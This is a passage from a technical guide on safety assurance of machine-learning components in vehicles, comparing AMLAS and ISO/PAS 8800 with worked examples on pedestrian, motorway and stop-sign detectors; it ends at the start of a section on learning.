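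It is unsettled whether four criteria are enough. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) raised the question in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, when they went through AMLAS with two makers of healthcare software. They asked, for example, where a change in the data distribution over time would belong, and reached no clear consensus. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) addresses drift by writing a requirement for it in the second stage and showing in the last stage that the system meets it. The same guidance warns that none of the four criteria mentions bias explicitly, and recommends considering it throughout. AMLAS allows extra criteria, so a team could also make bias a fifth one. That seems safer, because the team would then have to provide evidence for a specific claim about bias.

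### Verification data should be hard

The data stage produces three data sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare the candidates on the internal test data. They aren't allowed to see the verification data, which is used to test a model only after they consider it fit for release.

Paterson and colleagues require verification data to be accurate and relevant, but not balanced or complete. It should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. Hawkins and colleagues describe the aim as testing models "to breaking point". Their example is a car driving with its high beam on in fog and rain, on an icy road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. This situation is within the car's operating domain, but a data set representing normal driving would probably not include it.

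Suppose that 1 in 1,000 images of pedestrians shows somebody partly hidden in fog, and that the detector misses 40% of these people but only 1% of all others. A representative set of 5,000 images would contain about five foggy images. The detector would miss about two of the people in them, which would be hard to notice among roughly 50 other misses. If the set instead had 1,000 foggy images, the detector would miss about 400 people in them, and the problem would be obvious.

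With the extra foggy images, the overall miss rate no longer matches the rate on the road. On 1,000 foggy images and 4,000 ordinary ones, the detector misses 440 of 5,000, or 8.8%. The rate on the road is the average of the miss rates for each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs: 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 1%, or about 1.04%. Neither figure is much use alone, because neither shows that the detector misses 40% in fog. The team should report the miss rate for each condition.

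The patterns don't fit this advice very well. G3.1 covers all three data sets, and the claims below it include completeness and balance, which verification data are not supposed to need. Under the 2021 guidance, verification evidence should also show coverage of the conditions in the robustness requirements. The simplest solution is to write separate data requirements for the verification set that list the difficult conditions it must contain.

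Developers mustn't see the verification data because they can nearly always find a model that gets a particular image right. Such a model may still fail on other images of the same kind. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the degree of independence should depend on how critical the model is. Independence can mean using data from different hospitals, a separate team or a separate organisation.

The verification team's independence is limited, though, because both teams work from the same machine-learning safety requirements. If those allow an error of 5 pixels at 50 metres, the verification team will test for 5 pixels too. Picardi and colleagues included a partial remedy in the forerunner to AMLAS, where the verification team first encoded the requirements independently to check the developers' assumptions and find ambiguities. The later versions of AMLAS don't list this activity, but it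 would be worth adding back.

### The assumption and the justifications

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. Assumption A1.1, which sits next to the top claim in the first pattern, is that the system safety process has identified the requirements that apply to the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for this assumption to the safety case for the whole system. This division is reasonable, because the people building a detector can't analyse an entire car, but it leaves a large part of the search for concerns outside AMLAS. If the car's hazard analysis never considered people who cross the road away from crossings, the detector's team will have no requirement about them at any later stage, unless somebody notices the omission and goes back to the analysis.

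NHS Digital lists several methods for that earlier analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts examine how each part of a process might deviate from its intended working. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses prompts such as "what if" and "how could". In Imrie and colleagues' example of a delivery vehicle, a HAZOP established that about 20 time steps in an unsafe zone could put the goods at substantial risk, and this became a safety requirement. NHS Digital adds that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify hazards correctly and in time without healthcare professionals.

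Teams can easily neglect this work. Both manufacturers in the review by Laher and colleagues judged the safety of their models mostly from performance scores, and neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from system-level safety requirements. Two companies are a tiny sample, and they were describing their existing practice, not an attempt to follow AMLAS. Still, a team that works this way could have figures for every later stage but no evidence to support A1.1.

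The team must also write two justifications that the patterns leave as blanks in curly brackets. In J3.1 it explains why its types of data requirement are sufficient, and in J5.1 it justifies its approach to verification. (The 2025 article misprints J3.1 as J2.2.) A team could fill in J3.1 with "We consider relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness because AMLAS lists them", which would add nothing to coverage. A better answer would name the other types the team considered, such as bias, and give its reasons for including or rejecting each one. For J5.1, the team could explain which kinds of failure its tests and proofs could not reveal.

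The 2021 guidance also included J6.2, a justification of how well the team had identified the ways the model and its inputs might go wrong. It comes closer than any other element to addressing whether a list of concerns is complete. The 2025 deployment pattern no longer includes it, and teams should put it back.

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, offers a prototype tool that builds the safety case as the team adds documents. The tool also shows how much is left to do, which helps the team check that it has covered every stage. Someone still has to read the justifications and decide whether they are any good.

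### Feedback and monitoring

A team may go through the stages several times, because results at one stage can send it back to an earlier one. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers find that their model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, so they return to the data stage to collect more such images. Paterson and colleagues explain that when verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, the team can add them to the robustness requirements and then gather data to match. This lets a team add features it left off its original list, such as the sign's mounting, if somebody on the verification team thinks of school buses.

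Feedback also threatens independence. If the verification team gives developers the images that the model got wrong, they can fix the model for those images alone. It is better to tell them only the condition, such as low sun. Even then, the developers learn a little about the verification data in each round, so the team needs fresh images after several rounds.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after release. One of these, online monitoring, checks the component against its safety requirements while the system is running. If the component falls short, the system has to recover, for example by switching to another component or operating mode. But the car has no labels to compare its detections with, so it can't count the pedestrians it misses. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using indirect signs, such as inputs that differ from the training data or a low confidence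 score from the model.

Asking how such a monitor could fail leads to the other concern missing from the toy example, which is that the detector gives high confidence scores to unfamiliar things. A monitor that relies on those scores would give no warning when the car most needed one. This question leads to the concern fairly directly and is more likely to uncover it than asking what could go wrong with deployment.

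Offline monitoring checks for changes in the world or the organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. For example, a city might start to allow electric scooters on its crossings. The detector may still meet every requirement for pedestrians, so an online monitor would report no problem, but somebody needs to return to the first stage and consider whether the requirements should cover scooters.

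### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS mainly addresses offline supervised learning, in which the model doesn't keep learning while in use. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with models such as image classifiers, not generative AI such as large language models.

Imrie and colleagues at York have adapted the method for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages, but the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three data sets, because the agent generates its data by acting. The four criteria apply largely to the simulator, which has to reproduce real-world dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance). The training plan has to encourage exploration and revisiting of states where appropriate (balance). Engineers design the reward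 in the learning stage, but they also consider it in the requirements stage to see which safety requirements conflict with the agent's goal. For the delivery vehicle, staying out of unsafe zones and avoiding the obstacle can both conflict with reaching the destination.

AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448 for cars. The two levels affect each other. For example, a second sensor that doesn't use machine learning may relax the detector's requirements. If a later redesign removes that sensor, those requirements may become too weak even though the detector hasn't changed, and the team has to start again from scoping.

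## Deriving concerns with ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS leaves teams to combine its safety case with the standards for the whole vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, explains how work on an AI system fits with those standards. Like AMLAS, it sets out a lifecycle, but it also directs teams to the causes of failure in learned models and to desirable properties of models and data.

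### Scope and neighbouring standards

The specification covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is mainly about machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO 26262 deals with faults and ISO 21448 with functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI without replacing them. It can also apply where ISO 21448 doesn't. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance. The unit is outside the scope of ISO 21448 because it doesn't have to perceive the road.

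ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 both apply within an AI system, which consists of a learned model and the components that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the model and to the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 applies to the ordinary software inside the system and to the complete vehicle function. These two standards are enough for the battery-charge estimator studied in the paper, but functions that rely on cameras, lidar or radar also need ISO 21448.

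Concerns can easily arise at the boundary between ordinary software and the AI system. Software that shrinks camera images may have no faults under ISO 26262 and still make distant pedestrians too small for the model to detect. The list of concerns for the AI system should therefore include the ordinary software, at least for its effect on the model.

ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under the other two standards, so ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, much as AMLAS starts from assumption A1.1.

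That earlier work may allocate no safety requirements to an AI component. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. If the combination is mild enough, the rating is QM (quality management), and the hazard needs no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets its driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned module decides whether the car is on a motorway. It may mistake a similar road next to a motorway for the motorway itself, and offer hands-off driving where the system isn't designed to steer.

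This hazard could cause severe injuries, but it gets a QM rating under ISO 26262 because the situation is rare and drivers can normally control the car. Under ISO 21448, rarity doesn't exempt a hazard from further assessment, so this one needs more work. A team that used only the ISO 26262 rating to decide which components need a list of concerns would not write one for this module.

### Present status

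ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full International Standard. It marked the document for revision in February 2026. ISO has abandoned a plan for a two-part specification and instead registered two projects for a full standard on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements and the lifecycle. ISO has been working since June 2026 on a separate technical report about applying the 2024 text to automotive use cases.

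Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. Those later parts will probably be more useful for drawing up a list of concerns. Until they appear, the 2024 text is the one to use.

### The lifecycle

The table goes through the lifecycle in order, with a possible concern at each phase for the hands-off module.

| Phase | Objective | Main work products | Possible concern |
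|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated safety requirements | Establish what the vehicle needs from the AI system | Requirements from the vehicle-level analysis, as an input | No requirement mentions roads beside motorways |
| Input space definition | State which inputs the AI system must handle | Input space definition | The definition of "motorway" leaves out tunnels |
| Refined requirements | Specify complete and consistent AI safety requirements, and report the system's limits | AI safety requirements; known insufficiencies and where in the input space they occur | The accuracy requirement assumes good GPS reception |
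| Design | Choose and justify the technology and the measures that make it safe enough | Architecture; development process; implemented component | Two supposedly independent checks use the same map |
| Data | Define a dataset lifecycle, and find and counter dataset insufficiencies | Dataset lifecycle; dataset requirements; evidence from each phase and from safety analyses | Labels put some clips on the wrong road |
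| Verification and validation | Show that the AI system meets its requirements, alone and in the vehicle | Verification report; integrated AI system; validation report | All test roads are far from any other road |
| Safety analysis | Find AI errors and their causes, and support measures against them | Identified errors and causes; new or changed requirements and measures | The team corrects an error without finding its cause |
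| Operation | Keep the AI system safe after release | Field data; a re-evaluated safety argument; approval of any changed system | A new road opens beside the motorway |

The work products from refined requirements to validation come from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. For safety analysis and operation, the table lists the results of activities described by Abbaspour and colleagues and in the specification's contents list, not official work product names.

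The input space definition covers both the ODD, which Hawkins calls the semantic input space, and properties of the data such as image size and resolution, which Hawkins calls the "syntactic input space". If a supplier replaces the camera with one of a different resolution, the ODD doesn't change, because the car still drives on the same motorways in the same weather, but the module receives images unlike those in its training data. A team that asked only about the ODD could miss this.

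In the design phase, engineers must compare the development environment with the hardware on which the system will run, which should prompt them to check whether quantisation reduces accuracy. They must also justify their choice of AI technology, which is a good time to ask whether the function needs a learned model at all.

For verification, engineers derive test cases with a suitable combination of four methods from ISO 26262: analysing requirements, dividing inputs into classes that should behave alike, testing values at boundaries, and guessing at errors from knowledge or experience. The first three depend heavily on what is already written down. Error guessing can uncover a concern that isn't on the list, if the tester has seen something like it before. Verification must also provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, and testing only the stated requirements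 won't provide it. Skoglund and colleagues suggest methods that search for errors, such as sampling more heavily where the model is likely to fail.

"Validation" has three meanings in this lifecycle. Developers use a validation dataset to tune and compare models. Dataset validation checks that a dataset suits its purpose. AI system safety validation checks the finished system inside the vehicle. A progress report should state which of these the team has completed.

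Safety analysis has its own clause after testing, but the design and data phases also require it. Skoglund and colleagues explain that if a test reveals an error, engineers assess the risk, look for the root cause and define measures against it. The cause may lie in the requirements, the data or the model. For example, if the module mistakes a slip road for a motorway, adding images of slip roads will help only if a shortage of such images caused the mistake.

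Work on operation also starts early, because the refined requirements have to include those that support safety measures after release. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build models. It makes sense to give these tools their own entry on a list of stages, because a fault in the software that loads images, such as swapping the red and blue channels, could affect every model the team trains.

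### Two ways to justify a requirement

Under ISO/PAS 8800, every refined requirement must address a problem. As Hawkins restates the rule, a requirement may trace to an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or it may address and trace to possible factors or root causes behind functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. In both cases, the team must justify the requirement as a reasonable way to meet the allocated requirements or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiency.

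The hands-off module shows how much the two differ. Abbaspour and colleagues start from an allocated requirement that the car must use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its ODD. They analyse the hazard of leaving the ODD unnoticed and require the module to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the car must start handing control back to the driver within 100 milliseconds. An automotive engineer could derive these requirements from what the vehicle needs, without knowing about neural networks.

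A score of 0.80 is meaningful only if the model is well calibrated, which means it is right about 80% of the time when it gives that score. An overconfident module could give 0.95 on the road beside the motorway, and the car would carry on. To write a requirement about calibration, the engineer has to know that neural networks are often overconfident. Tracing a requirement to a root cause therefore depends on already knowing how learned models can fail.

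The specification provides some of this knowledge. It contains a causal model with classes of root cause, which ISO uses to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. ISO's August 2024 draft also has an annex whose headings form a short property-based list, including out-of-distribution data, distributional shift, confidence calibration and "alignment of intention". A careful reader of the annex would probably think of overconfidence, which the team in the toy example missed. They wouldn't think of stop signs on school bus arms from the headings, because that concern depends on knowing what is on the roads.

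Another source is experience, and Abbaspour and colleagues list insufficiencies found during operation among the inputs for deriving requirements. A team has none of these before its first release, so it has to use earlier products or published incidents. Although one link per requirement is enough for the specification, a team looking for concerns should try both approaches with every allocated requirement, asking what the vehicle needs and then which known weaknesses of learned models could prevent that need from being met.

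### The dataset lifecycle

Data have their own lifecycle, with six phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the design phase, the team decides how to obtain the data, for example by recording real roads or by simulation. In implementation, the team collects and labels the data. In maintenance, it deals with changes in the world, such as new road layouts.

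According to Hawkins, the lifecycle must include safety analyses that identify possible dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures, and there must be traceability between them and the AI safety requirements. For the hands-off module, the result could look like this:

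| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset insufficiency | Some clips of ordinary roads have the label "motorway" |
| Root cause | The labelling software matches each GPS position to the nearest large road |
| Possible violation | The module learns to offer hands-off driving on ordinary roads beside motorways |
| Countermeasure to prevent it | Two people check the label of every clip recorded within 30 metres of a motorway |
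| Countermeasure to mitigate it | Clips with doubtful labels have less weight in training |
| Dataset requirement | Every clip recorded within 30 metres of a motorway has a label that two people have confirmed |
| AI safety requirement it traces to | The module does not offer hands-off driving outside motorways |

The team can easily skip the root cause, but if it only corrects the wrong labels it has found, the software will produce new ones in the next batch. Looking for the cause also reveals related concerns, such as wrong labels where one road crosses over another.

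To find insufficiencies in the first place, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, compare four methods:

- **HAZOP**, described earlier for processes, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. It is systematic and finds a broad range of problems, but it depends on expert judgement.
- **Fault tree analysis** works backwards from a hazard to its possible causes. Somebody has to define the hazard first.
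- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** works forwards from each way in which part of the dataset, or a step such as labelling, could fail. It can miss problems that arise from several failures together.
- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks for unsafe control actions and interactions, including those in the training process. It generates many scenarios, which are hard to rank.

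A team that applies the HAZOP guide words to "clips of roads beside motorways" will quickly find three concerns: there are no such clips, there are fewer at night, or they have the wrong labels. But if nobody has listed these roads as part of the dataset, the team has nothing to apply the words to. Fault tree analysis may do better because it starts from a car that wrongly offers hands-off driving, so the team has to ask on which roads that could happen. It makes sense to use at least one method that starts from the data and one that starts from the hazard.

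Traceability is useful when something changes. If the manufacturer extends hands-off driving to dual carriageways, the team can follow the links from the changed safety requirement to the dataset requirements they need to review. But a traceable dataset requirement can still be a poor one. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues' dataset paper, a dataset must include labelled pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden. The tests for this requirement pass a sample at 70% and fail one at 70.1%.

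Anyone can check such a rule exactly, but a dataset can meet it without including any person who is more than 70% hidden, such as a child about to step out from between parked cars. The limit may be justified because barely visible people are hard to label, but the list of concerns then needs an entry for them.

### Properties at every stage

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires teams to identify data-related safety properties and use them as inputs at different phases of the dataset lifecycle. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues list nine properties, which they attribute to the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A team that considers each property at each of the six phases could ask 54 questions about its data, compared with six if it went through the phases alone.

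Completeness here means having all the required data elements, including metadata, and covering the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Independence means preventing information from leaking between datasets through their sources or collection methods. The table shows how one property can lead to a different question at each phase.

| Phase | A question about independence |
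|---|---|
| Requirements | Must the test roads differ from the training roads? |
| Design | Does the plan divide the data by place, or only at random? |
| Implementation | Did consecutive frames of one video end up in both sets? |
| Verification | Has anyone searched the two sets for near-identical images? |
| Validation | Do the results hold in a city that neither set contains? |
| Maintenance | Do new training images come from roads in the test set? |

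These questions matter in practice. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues report a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets that researchers use for building maps from sensor data. The same places often appear in the datasets' training, validation and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets geographically, the measured performance of the mapping methods dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful. A team that asked only "What could go wrong with the data?" might well have accepted the published division of these datasets.

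Hawkins, however, applies the specification with the four AMLAS data criteria instead of the nine properties, so two teams could both claim to follow ISO/PAS 8800 and ask quite different questions about similar data. The nine properties include independence, which isn't an AMLAS criterion, although AMLAS keeps verification data apart from development data. They also include temporality, which gives changes in the data over time an obvious place. Participants in the review by Laher and colleagues couldn't agree on where to put such changes. The nine don't explicitly include balance, though, which is an AMLAS criterion, so the safest course is to combine the two lists.

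ISO/PAS 8800 describes safety-related properties of AI systems that teams can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. Abbaspour and colleagues apply robustness, reliability, and bias and fairness to the hands-off module. For robustness, they limit the loss of accuracy when GPS positions are up to 5 metres out or camera images are blurred. For bias and fairness, they require that accuracy differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads.

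### What "complete and consistent" requires

One objective of the requirements phase is "a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" sufficient to ensure safety. The team must show a link and a justification for each requirement. It must also tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle where the AI system falls short, including any requirements it meets in only part of the input space.

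Under the tracing rule, every requirement must be linked to the problem it came from, but a set of requirements is complete only if every concern that applies has at least one adequate requirement. A team with a single well-justified requirement would satisfy the tracing rule, but its set would almost certainly be incomplete. The rule for data comes closer to ensuring completeness, because dataset requirements have to address the insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement. However, the team can only address the insufficiencies that its analysis has found.

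The nine requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for the hands-off module do not cover some GPS errors that could place the car on the wrong one of two neighbouring roads. Suppose the module's GPS position drifts by 8 metres over ten minutes and then stays there. This drift is too slow to trigger the alarm that one requirement sets for drifts of more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. Another requirement demands a check every ten minutes, but calls for recalibration or a switch to other sensors only if the drift exceeds 10 metres. The robustness requirement covers GPS errors only up to 5 metres, so the module does not have to be robust to the constant 8-metre error that remains.

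Consistency is also hard to achieve. The module must classify its location correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits don't contradict each other, but the 99% limit is so much weaker that it adds no constraint, and a test engineer who checked only that limit could pass an unsafe module. Abbaspour and colleagues present their list as a proof of concept and say that it isn't exhaustive. Still, every requirement on it has a source, so tracing alone would not have exposed either problem.

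The team also has to work out how strict the requirements should be. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If a car travelling at 100 km/h makes one false classification every ten hours, that is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, the team would have to show that at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help with this step because it assumes that engineers have already turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, they haven't done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself and the driver must take over on request.

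The specification leaves much to judgement. ISO explains that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make its own safety argument. In the rules that Hawkins restates, refined safety requirements must be "reasonable", measures "sufficient" and combinations of test methods "appropriate". *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) also says the specification does not prescribe how to verify and quantify what it requires. The same paper states that teams must generate synthetic edge cases, but Hawkins includes no such rule among the requirements for data or testing. A team should check claims like this against the specification before building a process on them.

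A team can make errors less likely by tracing in both directions. For each concern on its list, it should name the requirement that deals with it or explain why none is necessary. It can also argue separately that the list is complete. The example safety argument in ISO's draft includes a suitable device for this, the assurance claim point, where engineers give their reasons for trusting an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. For the hands-off module, they could attach one to the step "we have considered every cause of a false motorway classification" and record who looked for causes, which methods they used and which kinds of road they considered.

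## Worked example: a stop-sign detector taken through the stages

Following a single component from start to finish shows which concerns the stages reveal and which they can still miss. Hawkins's January 2025 report on ISO/PAS 8800 for the British standards body BSI and the 2025 AMLAS article by Paterson and colleagues both use the example of a camera-based detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The example is illustrative, not a deployed system. Hawkins covers one pass through a lifecycle that a real team would repeat many times.

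The two accounts mostly agree, but some details appear in only one of them.

| Detail | Hawkins (ISO/PAS 8800) | Paterson and colleagues (AMLAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on false detections | Unclear wording, with a figure of 99% | Less than 1% per frame |
| Position within 1.2 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
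| Images from German roads | About 52,000 in 43 classes, with 20% held back for internal tests | No numbers |
| YOLO model that starts from a truck's network | Yes | Yes |
| Haze test, passed up to a perturbation of 0.5 | A result for the selected model, "Model 3b" | An illustrative plot |
| Compressed model for deployment | No deployment stage | Yes |

Calculations without a named source are the author's own working.

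### Scoping: how many misses the car can tolerate

The vehicle's safety analysis first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers combine this number with how many signs the car expects to meet, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so they also decide how many of those frames need a detection. This leads to three safety requirements:

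- **Detection:** the detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detection:** where there is no stop sign, the chance of reporting one is below 1% in each frame.
- **Position:** the detector places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Neither source gives the numbers behind the 95%, so a reviewer can't check it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the same step for a component that spots No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It has 12 frames to find the sign and confirms it after at least six detections. If it misses the sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of failing to confirm it is

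P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

P reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin.

Suppose the stop-sign car meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one every 10,000 miles. That is a limit of one missed sign in 5,000, the same as Pai's. With Pai's confirmation rule and a miss rate of 5% per frame, P is about one in 2 million, so the car seems very safe.

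But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a sign once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 5% of signs in every frame they appear in and finds all the others every time. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector meets the 95% requirement but still misses one sign in 20, which is 250 times the limit. The missed signs could easily have something in common, such as being the hand-held kind that British school crossing patrols carry.

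Pai accepts that the frames aren't independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements and wants the team to verify them on realistic sequences, including the limit on missing a whole sign. None of the three requirements in the stop-sign example sets such a limit. The first concern on the list is therefore that the 95% is an average over frames, so the detector could reach it while missing some signs entirely.

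At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate just under 1% allows almost 18 false stop signs a minute, so the car is safe only if later software filters them out. Somebody needs to record that the requirement depends on that software. Hawkins words this requirement so that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which a developer could read as permission to report a non-existent sign with 98% confidence. The 80 metres is also too short for a wet road, as calculated earlier.

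### Requirements: one score for three needs

Both sources translate the three safety requirements into a single score, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Under a second requirement, the detector must achieve the same score across the expected range of six environmental features, such as rain and fog.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes below a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) explains that average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and that mean average precision is the average of this area over the object classes.

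Precision p(r) is never more than 1, and beyond the highest recall the detector reaches, R, the curve adds nothing. Therefore

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr ≤ R.

A detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of frames at best and never reports a false one has an average precision of exactly 0.90, so it passes. But it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice what the detection requirement allows.

Software that samples the curve at fixed points gives slightly different results. COCO, a standard set of test images, uses 101 points, so the same detector would score 91/101, or about 0.901. PASCAL VOC, an older challenge, used 11 points, according to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018). The detector would score 10/11 with that method, or about 0.909. The score can therefore be a little higher than the recall.

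A detector can also pass while breaking the limit on false detections. Suppose the test has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 frames with none. The detector finds 950 of the signs and reports a false sign in 50 of the empty frames, giving every detection the same confidence. Precision and recall are both 0.95. Oksuz and colleagues show that when the precision-recall curve has a single point, average precision is the product of the two, here 0.9025. The detector passes, but its false-detection rate is 5%, five times the limit.

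The team could also misread the word "mean". If they average over all 43 classes, a detector that scores 0.93 on 42 of them and never finds a stop sign gets 0.908. The phrase "in detecting a stop sign" in the requirement should rule this out, but standard software reports the average over classes by default.

Position is the hardest of the three to infer from the score. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is high enough, often 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box centred on the sign but with only 71% of its width and height has an IoU of 0.5. If the car judges distance from the size of that box, it will estimate that a sign 80 metres away is about 113 metres away. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the car would need the box's width to be accurate to about 1.5%. For a sign 75 centimetres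 wide, that is about a quarter of a pixel on the camera from the earlier pedestrian example. The car probably needs a map or another sensor to meet the position requirement at this range.

To validate the 0.90 IoU threshold, both sources would calculate distances from the images and show that every box that fails the threshold also violates the position requirement. The team needs to know the converse, that every box that violates the position requirement fails the threshold. The box that puts the sign at 113 metres is a counterexample, because it violates the requirement but passes the threshold.

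Raising the target to 0.95 would ensure that the detector can reach 95% recall, but perhaps only at a threshold so low that it also reports many false signs. Oksuz and colleagues point out that average precision doesn't indicate which threshold to use. It would be better to set separate requirements for recall, false detections per empty frame, and position error in metres, all measured at the threshold the car will use. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value can rarely define safe performance. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) starts from a definition of a safe detection instead. For pedestrians, the predicted box has to contain the whole labelled box, which a developer can check one image at a time.

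### Data: more combinations than images

Both sources list five data requirements. The images have to be representative of those from the car's camera, the signs have to be ones found on UK roads, and each box has to contain the whole sign even if something hides part of it. The data should also include the same number of images of each sign and examples of every viable combination of the six environmental features.

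The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't apply in Britain. This doesn't add the British signs that Germany lacks. Hawkins asks for equal numbers of every sign in the British traffic sign regulations, and the German data presumably contain no images of some of them.

The features have these levels:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
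| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | 3 |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Across 43 classes, there are 74,304 cells but only about 52,000 images, so at least 22,000 cells would be empty before the team removes unviable combinations.

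How much the removal helps depends on which combinations the team considers viable. If the team decides that glare can't occur in medium or heavy rain or fog, 756 combinations remain for each class, or 32,508 cells. There would then be enough images to fill every cell, with an average of 1.6 per cell. One or two images are enough to show that a combination is present, but far too few to estimate how often the detector fails in it.

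Hawkins reports that an analysis of the features found too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. Counting images one feature at a time can miss an empty combination. For example, a data set may have thousands of foggy images and thousands of dark ones but none that are both. A practical compromise is to require images for every pair of levels from different features. There are 183 such pairs for each class, or 7,869 in total.

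The data may be less varied than 52,000 images suggests. Hawkins doesn't name the data set, but the figures match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes it as 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from about 10 hours of daytime video. It has 30 images of each physical sign, all from one pass by the car, which means 1,728 signs, or about 40 per class. (It is a coincidence that 1,728 is also the number of combinations.) Rain, fog, ambient light and damage stay the same during one pass, so each class can show at most about 40 of their 144 combinations.

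Using this data set would raise two more concerns. Its images are cropped around single signs, so they can train a model to name a sign but not to find one in a full frame. The related detection set, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images. The images also come from daytime video, which provides little data for the "dark" level of ambient light.

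The internal test data is also a concern. Hawkins says the team sets aside 20% of the images in each class, but not whether it keeps images of the same physical sign together. If it picks images at random, the chance that all 30 images of a sign stay in the development data is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Nearly every sign would then have images in both sets, and the model could pass the test by remembering signs from training. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by assigning all images of a sign to the same set. Checking the data for independence, one of the properties in ISO/PAS 8800, would directly raise this question, but checking it against the four AMLAS criteria would not.

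### Learning: a lucky candidate

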